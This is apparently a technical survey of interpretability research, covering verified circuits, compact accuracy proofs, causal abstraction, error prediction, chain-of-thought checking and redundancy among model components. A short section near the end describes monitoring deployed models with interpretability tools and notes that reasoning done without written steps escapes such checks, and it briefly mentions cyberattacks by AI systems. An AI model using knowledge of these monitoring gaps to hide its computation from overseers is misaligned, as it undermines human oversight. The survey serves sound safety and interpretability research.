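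| Images | Components in the network | Sampling-based circuits that were robust | Average size, sampling-based | Average size, proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
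| Runways | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were all robust by construction. It is more informative that most sampling-based circuits failed and that the proved ones were only slightly larger. But three images are a very small sample. Sampling also took less than a second, and a search that checked many points in the region might have done better.

The result also depends on the size of the region. For handwritten digits, increasing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 made every sampling-based circuit fail. The proved circuits then needed an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is nearly the whole network, so they explain very little about it.

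Hadad and colleagues also addressed the choice of replacement values, which had a large effect on the IOI results. A circuit is patching-robust if it stays within the tolerance on the chosen images when the other components are given any activity that some image in the region could produce. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero were patching-robust, as were 33% to 63% of those found by setting them to their average activity. The circuits with proofs were of similar size and took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

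Removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. If two components cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though removing either one alone changes it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust and two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of the activity it produces in the input region.

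### Why language models are harder

The digit network has only 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models. The inputs to language models are a further problem, because text changes by whole tokens and can't be varied by small amounts as an image can. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible texts of ten tokens. Proofs about all of them are practical only if the texts have some structure that lets a verifier treat many together.

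Transformers also contain operations that are difficult to verify. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, involves a square root and a division. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) avoided these operations by training a model the size of GPT-2 small with a simpler form of attention, removing the normalisation, and replacing some attention heads with short programs. The resulting circuit for closing quotation marks has only three edges, and a solver proved that it chooses the right kind of mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set.

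There were so few prompts that running the circuit on each one would have established the same thing. The solver added a proof that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream. Somani states that these proofs apply to the modified model, not the original. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that gave exact results contained all 144 attention heads.

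Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, left GPT-2 small unchanged and tried to prove a narrower property, that a head keeps attending most to the same token when the vectors representing the input tokens change slightly. They examined two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as detectors of repeated names. When each number in the token vectors could change by up to 0.0005, they could prove this for one head on all 60 test prompts, but for the other on only one.

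These changes are much smaller than replacing a word. The researchers estimate that even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A missing proof doesn't show that a head is unstable. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the researchers could certify 41.1% of cases, but a direct search found no counterexample in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the method also relies on an error estimate from samples, so those results are not strict proofs.

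Statistical guarantees are easier to extend to larger models. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeated the search for a circuit on random subsets of the example prompts and kept only the components that appeared consistently. If each subset leaves out an example with probability $q$, and a component must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, its place in the circuit is guaranteed to survive

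$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln q} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the set of examples. With $q = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example. The researchers used 1,000 subsets and 99.9% confidence. In GPT-2 small, their IOI circuit had 58% fewer edges than one found by EAP-IG alone and was equally accurate. But this guarantee concerns the stability of the search, and a circuit can be stable without matching the model. It also doesn't cover a change of wording that replaces most of the examples.

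### Proving that a model is accurate

The digit network was 95.2% accurate, so a circuit that matched it perfectly would make the same mistakes. The main test used by Hadad and colleagues compares only the logit of the correct digit, so their proofs don't guarantee that the circuit and the network choose the same digit. They also tried stricter tests that compare the winning class or all the logits. Somani's proof instead compares the circuit with a program that gives the right answers. It establishes that the circuit is correct on those prompts, but a full model could still behave differently from its circuit.

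Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a model's exact accuracy can be found by running it on all of them. This counts as a proof, but a very long one, and it grows exponentially with the length of the list.

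Each model's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, the researchers could prove that a model is right on a complicated list if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the list 5, 9, 30, 12, these include 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. Each simple list helps cover many complicated ones, so the proof has far fewer cases to check.

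| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the model copies whichever of them would do the most harm. The researchers call this pessimal ablation, because it gives the unexplained parts of the model the worst possible values instead of typical ones. The bound of 70.2% therefore means that this proof can't rule out failures on 30% of lists, not that the models actually fail that often.

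### What makes the bound loose

A bound becomes loose when the proof combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of a model respond to the same number. If the number is 1, they contribute −3 and +4 to the score of the right answer, and if it is 2, they contribute +4 and −3. The total is always 1, but a proof that adds the minimum of each part gives a lower bound of −6. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of a shared number from one part to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the accuracy they could prove with the shortest method in the table fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

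A more faithful explanation also gives a tighter bound. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, because the main pattern in the relevant matrix is about 620 times as strong as the next. Among proofs of the same type, models in which this pattern was more dominant generally had higher bounds.

Small errors can still add up in a proof. That matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of these separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer guaranteed any useful accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't build up in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical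 behaviour instead of strict proofs.

Accuracy is also an average, so a bound on it can hide a context where the model fails. The head copies numbers below about 7 less cleanly than larger ones, but only roughly 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such small numbers. A model could get all of those lists wrong and still have a proved accuracy of 99.9%.

Later work has used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied models that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the reorderings of a set of objects. Its explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations of similar models did, which suggests the new explanation was more complete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

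The main practical difficulty is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single set of features. The proof limits the error $\varepsilon_l$ of this description at layer $l$ by

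$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $e_l$ is the new error at that layer. If $K_l$ is 2 at every layer, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron and the proof treats them separately. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions raised that share to 60% and made its reconstruction of the model's activity almost no worse. The method gives informative bounds for a single MLP layer, but the errors are still too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

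## Using causal models to sort inputs and predict errors

Researchers can prove that a circuit matches its model only for small networks or very small changes to the input. In larger models, they can instead test whether the network's activity follows the steps of a simple algorithm. They write the algorithm as a causal model, which lists the quantities the algorithm computes and how each one depends on the others. Researchers have used causal models to find the inputs on which a description of a network holds, and to predict which of a network's answers will be wrong.

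### Aligning a causal model with a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. If so, some location in the network should hold the value of $S$.

An interchange intervention can test this. For the input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. If $S$ instead comes from the input (4, 5, 6), the causal model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the same change in the network by replacing the activity at the chosen location with the activity that (4, 5, 6) produces there. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the location held only $x$, the network would answer 9, and if it held the total, the network would answer 15. If the network didn't use the location, it would still answer 6.

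Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big\{N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = C_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big\}$$

Here $D$ is a set of input pairs, $b$ is the input that the network processes, and $s$ is the input that supplies the new value. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer after the swap at location $L$, and $C_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's answer after the same swap of $S$.

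Geiger and colleagues swapped whole vectors, but a network may store a quantity along a few directions that involve many neurons. A later method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds these directions by training. If the rows of the matrix $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + Q^{\top}Q\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activity on the two inputs. Suppose two neurons store a quantity as the average of their activity. They have the values 1 and 3 on input $b$, and 5 and 5 on input $s$. The swap gives them the values 4 and 6, so the average of 5 comes from $s$ and the difference of 2 comes from $b$. DAS adjusts $Q$ to make the causal model's predicted answers as probable as possible after the swaps, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

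Swaps are a stricter test than probes. In a comparison by Geiger and colleagues, probes could read a quantity from nearly every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few. The quantity was present at the other locations, but the network didn't use it there in the way the causal model proposed.

### Finding the inputs that a causal model explains

An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the causal model could be right about most inputs, or wrong about how the network works and still predict many answers correctly. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap gives the result the causal model predicts.

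They tested this on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. They took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the answer the causal model predicted, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other.

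For almost all the phrases in the causal model, BERT had a substantial group of this kind. The groups were much smaller in an older type of network, which got only 46% of the test right, compared with BERT's 88%. But the researchers required only one pair in each group for which the swap should change the answer, so the other pairs could pass even if the swap had no effect.

The search is also very strict, since one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) relax this requirement in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and allow different causal models for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it solved the task perfectly, then used DAS to test each layer for each number alone, the sum of each pair, and the total.

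Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their total. Between these layers, the swaps for single numbers and pairs only partly succeeded. Among the pairs, $x + y$ fitted best. Pîslar and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 can attend to $x$ but not to $z$ when it processes $y$.

The total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, even before the network had added anything. Transferring everything that determines the answer will always transfer the answer, so this hypothesis explains nothing about the steps in between. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it for the inputs they leave unexplained. A combined causal model assigns every input either to one of the informative hypotheses or to the trivial model. Its strength is

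$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

and its faithfulness is the IIA on the inputs it does explain.

To build the combined model, the researchers choose a minimum faithfulness and test every pair of inputs under each hypothesis. A pair scores 1 if the swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. For each hypothesis, they add inputs to a group, highest scores first, as long as the group's average stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

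In an example with eight inputs, the scores of all 28 pairs add up to 8, so the hypothesis is right on 29% of swaps. A group of five of these inputs has ten pairs with a total score of 4.5, so faithfulness rises to 45%, but the hypothesis then explains only five of the eight inputs.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models explained more inputs than single ones when the minimum faithfulness was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. Pîslar and colleagues found the same pattern in a second network, which they trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". At layer 10, no single hypothesis about how the network handles $X$ explained more than half of the 64 possible expressions with perfect faithfulness. A model that combined the value of $X$ before and after its own "not" explained 75%, and another combined model explained 88%.

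At 80% faithfulness, every hypothesis explained all 64 expressions, so this standard doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses. One likely reason is that the answer is always "true" or "false", so many swaps will agree with a wrong hypothesis by chance.

The figures for combined models are high partly because each hypothesis has to explain only the inputs chosen for it. The threshold also applies only within each group, so a failed swap between inputs in different groups doesn't count. For the logic task, the researchers trained each alignment on 4,096 pairs of expressions, the same as the total number of possible pairs, so most of the pairs used for scoring had probably been used in training too. The test of the formula for the three retrieval mechanisms in lists of linked facts was harder in this respect, because it used combinations left out of the fitting.

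The resulting map of inputs is also only a list, so assigning a new input to a hypothesis requires running more swaps. The unexplained inputs are not errors, because both networks answered every input correctly.

### Transplanting a variable to predict an error

To predict errors, a researcher has to connect the causal model to the accuracy of the answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) assume that a model which is consistently right on a task must be using a systematic method. If the model stops using that method on a new input, its answer is more likely to be wrong. They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

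One of their tasks is a version of indirect object identification in which the correct answer is the name that is not repeated. The causal model's one intermediate variable is whether that name came first or second. DAS located this variable in 256 dimensions of the residual stream, in layers 9 to 12, at the end of the repeated name's second mention. This resembles the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where the heads that detect the repeated name also mostly transmit a position.

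Counterfactual simulation uses this variable to check a new prompt. Suppose the model answers the new prompt with the name that came first. The researchers copy the variable's activity from the new prompt into a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, for example one that mentions Mary and then John. If the variable means what it usually does, the model should now answer "Mary". They repeat this with $k$ familiar prompts and use the success rate as the score:

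$$f(x_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}_i = \text{expected}_i\}$$

If nine of ten familiar prompts give the expected name, the score is 0.9. A low score means the activity from the new prompt doesn't work in the usual way, so the model's answer to that prompt is suspect.

Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's own answer or the new prompt. In this task, the prompt reveals which name is correct, so taking the position from the prompt checks the variable against the truth. Taking it from the model's answer checks only that the variable and the answer agree. A model that computed the wrong position and then followed it would pass the second check, so that check could miss the failure described in the first section as a wrong value.

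Their other method, value probing, needs no transplant. They train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the activity and use the probability of the most likely value as the score. If the classifier gives 95% to "first" and 5% to "second", the score is 0.95. A lower score means the value is less clear, and the idea is that an unclear value is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. The method can't detect a value that is clear but wrong.

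### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues used four tasks besides the names task. In PriceTag, the model judges whether a price lies between two bounds, and in RAVEL it names the country a city is in. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In UnlearnHP, the model has to follow instructions to pretend that it knows nothing about Harry Potter and avoid identifying passages from the books.

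The researchers found the variables and trained the classifiers on ordinary prompts, then changed each task in two ways that should not affect the correct method. In PriceTag, they changed the currency or added typos. In the names task, they used Chinese names or new wording, and in RAVEL, they changed the language or the examples. In MMLU, they replaced the letters A to D with words such as "Alfa" and "Bravo", or added a fifth option saying that the correct answer was A. In UnlearnHP, they used longer passages or reworded the question.

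They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. Confidence scores use the probability that the model gives to the first few tokens of its output or to the tokens that contain the answer. Ordinary probes are classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activity at the last token of the prompt or outside the causal variable. The known-name features discussed earlier are also internal signals of this kind, but they reflect how familiar a name is and are not specific to the question.

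The measure is again the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

On average, counterfactual simulation improved the AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods on the changed tasks, and it did best on eight of the ten changes. These are the results for one change in each task, with the best version of each method:

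| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, in Chinese | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
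| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Value probing was usually worse. It scored 0.777 on PriceTag with a different currency but only 0.611 on the Chinese names, where it did worse than the confidence score.

Part of the benefit comes from examining the right location. On the Chinese names, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.607, and the same kind of probe trained on the causal variable reached 0.806. Transplanting the variable brought the AUROC to 0.997. Many other features predicted correctness on ordinary prompts, but few still did after the change, and most of those influence the answer.

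### Where the advantage is small

On unchanged prompts, using a causal model often did not improve error prediction. Confidence scores predicted errors on MMLU slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 against 0.785). Ordinary probes at the last token did better on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919).

In a more detailed test on RAVEL, the benefit grew with the size of the change. The researchers gave the model two examples of cities in one country before asking about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, accuracy barely fell, from 90% to 89%, and confidence scores and counterfactual simulation predicted errors equally well, both at about 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score predicted errors less well, at 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. A user who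 expects only familiar inputs would therefore gain little from counterfactual simulation.

Even under changed conditions, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.04 in three of the table's five rows. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak result on MMLU to an incomplete causal model. Questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so the only variable available was the position of the chosen option. This variable can show whether the model is selecting an option in the usual way, but not whether it can do the algebra.

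To use counterfactual simulation, someone has to propose a causal model of the task, collect inputs that the language model answers correctly, and use DAS to find the variable. In these experiments, that took 10,000 pairs of correct examples for each task. Checking each new answer then takes $k$ extra runs of the language model, and Huang and colleagues left the 70-billion-parameter Llama out of this test because of the computation required. Unlike ordinary probes, the method needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare or hard to collect.

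A location can also pass the swap tests and still predict errors poorly. Locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily both when it answers correctly and when it doesn't. If so, the errors would arise later, and a check on an early module would miss them.

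### Checking written reasoning

A causal model of a single task has limited use when a language model writes out a long solution, because each step may involve a different calculation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) looks for general signs of error in each step without first specifying how the model should carry out that step.

They used a method similar to the one Anthropic's researchers applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with interpretable substitutes called transcoders and made a graph of influences for each step the model wrote. They kept the parts of the graph responsible for most of the influence, typically 80%, and summarised them with statistics such as the number of active features, the layers they belong to and how densely they are connected. A classifier trained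 on these statistics then estimated whether the step was right.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, true-or-false logic, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program checked the steps in the arithmetic and logic problems. For the word problems, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its judgements by hand.

| Task | Best earlier method, AUROC | Graph method, AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
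|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
| Logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% |
| Word problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

The graph therefore contains information about errors that the earlier methods missed, but a developer would still face many false alarms. In the logic task, only 0.2% of steps were wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, a setting that catches 95% of errors would flag the two wrong steps and about 790 correct ones.

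The signs of error differed greatly between the three tasks, so a classifier trained to detect faulty additions is poor at detecting faulty steps in a word problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct arithmetic produces very consistent graphs, which makes departures easy to detect. This would explain why the method worked best on arithmetic, and it also implies that the classifier learns what is normal for one kind of task.

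Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to choose individual features to change, and in some cases this corrected the mistake. This is evidence that at least some of the features help cause the errors. However, the graphs describe the modified model, whose transcoders only approximate the original layers. They say the method takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a tool for studying failures.

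Neither approach provides a detector that works for all tasks. Huang and colleagues' method needs a causal model and can handle changes in how a known task is presented. Zhao and colleagues' method needs no causal model but requires examples of errors from each kind of task.

### Descriptions that fail on new data

The main objection to all these methods is that they rely on a simplified description, which may fit familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using small transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer and checked whether the model still gave the same answers.

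Four dimensions were enough for the simplified version to agree almost perfectly with the original model on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the simplified version often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to do worse on new arrangements than it did.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the position with the largest attention weight. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements of ordinary depth, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Matching the original on one kind of new data therefore didn't guarantee matching it on another.

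The same problem appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. One head that seemed to work as an induction head agreed with its simplified version 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

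Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified bracket models kept strong, coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost weaker ones that matter on harder inputs. Building the simplification from more varied data might help, but it could still miss features that are weak everywhere. The researchers changed one component at a time in small models, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain.

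The same objection applies to DAS, because it chooses its directions on familiar inputs and a direction can fail on others, as the tens-digit directions in Llama-3 did. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids the problem by testing whether the variable still works on each new input. If the description doesn't hold there, the score falls. But a low score can be a false alarm, because the model may reach the right answer in another way or represent the variable along a slightly different direction.

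### A theorem about shifted data

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, turned this objection into a theorem. It compares a model with a simpler predictor built from an explanation of it. Suppose their average losses on the original data differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$, but there is a region $A$ of the inputs where the simpler predictor's loss is higher by at least $\delta$ on average. Now replace a share $\lambda$ of the data with inputs drawn from $A$. On the new data,

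$$\text{loss of the explanation} - \text{loss of the model} \ge \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

The proof is that inputs drawn from $A$ contribute at least $\lambda\delta$ to the difference, and the remaining data can reduce it by at most $(1-\lambda)\varepsilon_0$ because the two predictors performed almost equally well on the original data.

For example, suppose the loss is the error rate, and the two error rates differ by at most 1 percentage point overall, but the explanation is wrong 50 points more often in $A$. If 20% of the data is drawn from $A$, the error rates will differ by at least 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9 points. An explanation with a good average score can therefore do much worse when the data shifts towards inputs it handles badly.

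The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a shift is, and it assumes that the region $A$ exists. Li argues that any explanation simpler than its model must differ from the model somewhere, but differing in a few places need not produce a large error over a region that matters. Li's summary of the result also says that the shift leaves the model itself unchanged, but the proof only shows that the model's loss changes by at most $\lambda$ times the largest possible loss. In this example that limit is 20 points, which is more than the guaranteed gap.

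Li's solution is to use several explanations that are about equally accurate instead of one. The examples come from tables of data, such as customer records, not from the internal activity of language models. Combining several explanations should reduce errors that only one of them makes. But the combination is itself an explanation, so the theorem also applies to it if the explanations are wrong about the same region.

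Another response is to leave the problem region $A$ unexplained, as Pîslar and colleagues do with the trivial model. An explanation that makes no claim about $A$ can't be wrong there. But it is difficult to recognise that a new input belongs to $A$, because this requires a check on each input, such as counterfactual simulation. A proof that a circuit stays close to its model throughout a region would also rule out large errors there, but such proofs are still impractical for large language models.

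### Use by AI companies

AI companies already use interpretability tools in safety work, but they have moved away from trying to explain every mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

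One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model computes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a method that checks only written steps will miss more of its computation. The team also needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems, and often has to work out which parts of the context led to the model's decision.

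Some of the newer tools translate a model's activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activity vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The method needs no causal model of a task, so it can be used on open-ended work where nobody has one. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the tool's findings with other methods when they used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

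Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

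## Components in parallel: redundancy, shared errors and self-repair

A language model's answer usually depends on many components, so an error in one of them need not make the answer wrong. For example, when Nikankin and colleagues removed all of Llama3-8B's neurons for a rule that applied to certain sums, the model still got most of those sums right. Having many components protects the answer less if they fail in the same contexts.

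### When either of two modules is enough

Suppose two modules each work in 80% of contexts, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them works. The pair fails only when both modules fail, so its reliability is

$$R_{\text{pair}} = 1 - P(\text{both fail})$$

Suppose two modules each work in 80% of contexts, and the pair works whenever at least one of them does. If they fail in exactly the same contexts, the pair also works in 80%. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of contexts, so the pair works in 96%. If their failures never overlap, the pair always works. We therefore can't calculate the pair's reliability from each module's average reliability alone.

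For two modules that each fail with probability $q$, the missing quantity is the correlation $\varphi$ between their failures:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q^2 + \varphi\,q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.2$ and a correlation of 0.5, both modules fail in 12% of contexts and the pair works in 88%.

This calculation assumes that a failed module does no harm. That is reasonable for a miss, where the module adds nothing and the other one determines the answer. But if the failed module writes a wrong value, the answer depends on whether it or the correct module has the stronger effect.

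### Adding many contributions

Components in a transformer compete in this way because their outputs add up in the residual stream. Suppose $n$ components each contribute to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Across contexts, each contribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The model answers correctly when the sum is positive.

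The sum has mean $n\mu$. Its variance includes $n$ individual variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, which gives $n\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)\rho]$. If the sum is roughly normally distributed, the probability that it is positive depends on its mean divided by its standard deviation:

$$P(\text{right}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)$$

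Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.5, a single contribution favours the right answer 69.1% of the time. Adding more contributions has these effects:

| Number of contributions | Accuracy at ρ = 0 | Accuracy at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 25 | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 93.5% |
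| Unlimited | 100% | 94.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 25 contributions only as accurate as about seven independent ones. As $n$ grows, the fraction under the square root approaches $1/\rho = 10$, so adding contributions can't raise accuracy above that of ten independent ones, which is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{0.1})$, or about 94.3%.

The normal approximation can be misleading when failures have a common cause. Suppose the contributions are independent within each kind of context, but $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.5 in 90% of contexts and −0.5 in the other 10%. In the second kind, each contribution favours the right answer 30.9% of the time, but 25 together favour it only 0.6% of the time. As more components are added, overall accuracy approaches 90%, because the model becomes almost always right in the first kind of context and almost always wrong in the second.

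A model can also be less reliable than its best component. Suppose one head contributes 2 logits to the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it almost always favours that answer. If 24 other components each add independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total favours the right answer only 66% of the time. Multiplying the head's output by five raises this to 97%. Rai and colleagues improved GPT-2 XL's handling of parentheses in a similar way, by amplifying its most reliable heads.

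### Evidence about shared failures

Applying the formula to a real model requires knowing how strongly its components' contributions are correlated. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It fitted linear formulas to test whether each head's query, key and value vectors can be predicted from those of other heads. The query and key vectors determine where the head attends, and the value vectors carry the information it copies.

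In Llama-3.1 8B, five well-chosen heads accounted for an average of 76% of the variance in another head's keys on ordinary web text. A single head accounted for about half of the variance in another's keys in the trained model, but less than 5% in a copy with random weights, so the similarity develops during training. In copies of OLMo-2 published from many stages of training, a head's best predictors were increasingly in its own layer as training progressed.

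Heads that carry much of the same information could fail together. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so a misleading signal from an earlier layer can reach many of them at once. But one head's output can be predictable from the others' without the heads failing together. If two heads always had exactly opposite outputs, each output would predict the other perfectly, but their contributions would cancel out. The errors may also lie in the 24% of the variance that the other heads don't explain.

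The evidence of redundancy is also weaker for what heads write than for where they attend. In OLMo-2, the weights that produce different heads' values shared almost no directions at any stage of training, while the weights for keys overlapped more and more. When the researchers replaced half of Llama-3.1 8B's key vectors with predictions from other heads, its average score on a set of maths tests fell by 2.0 percentage points from 36.8%. Replacing half of its value vectors lowered the score by 4.3 points, so the part that other heads can't predict affects answers.

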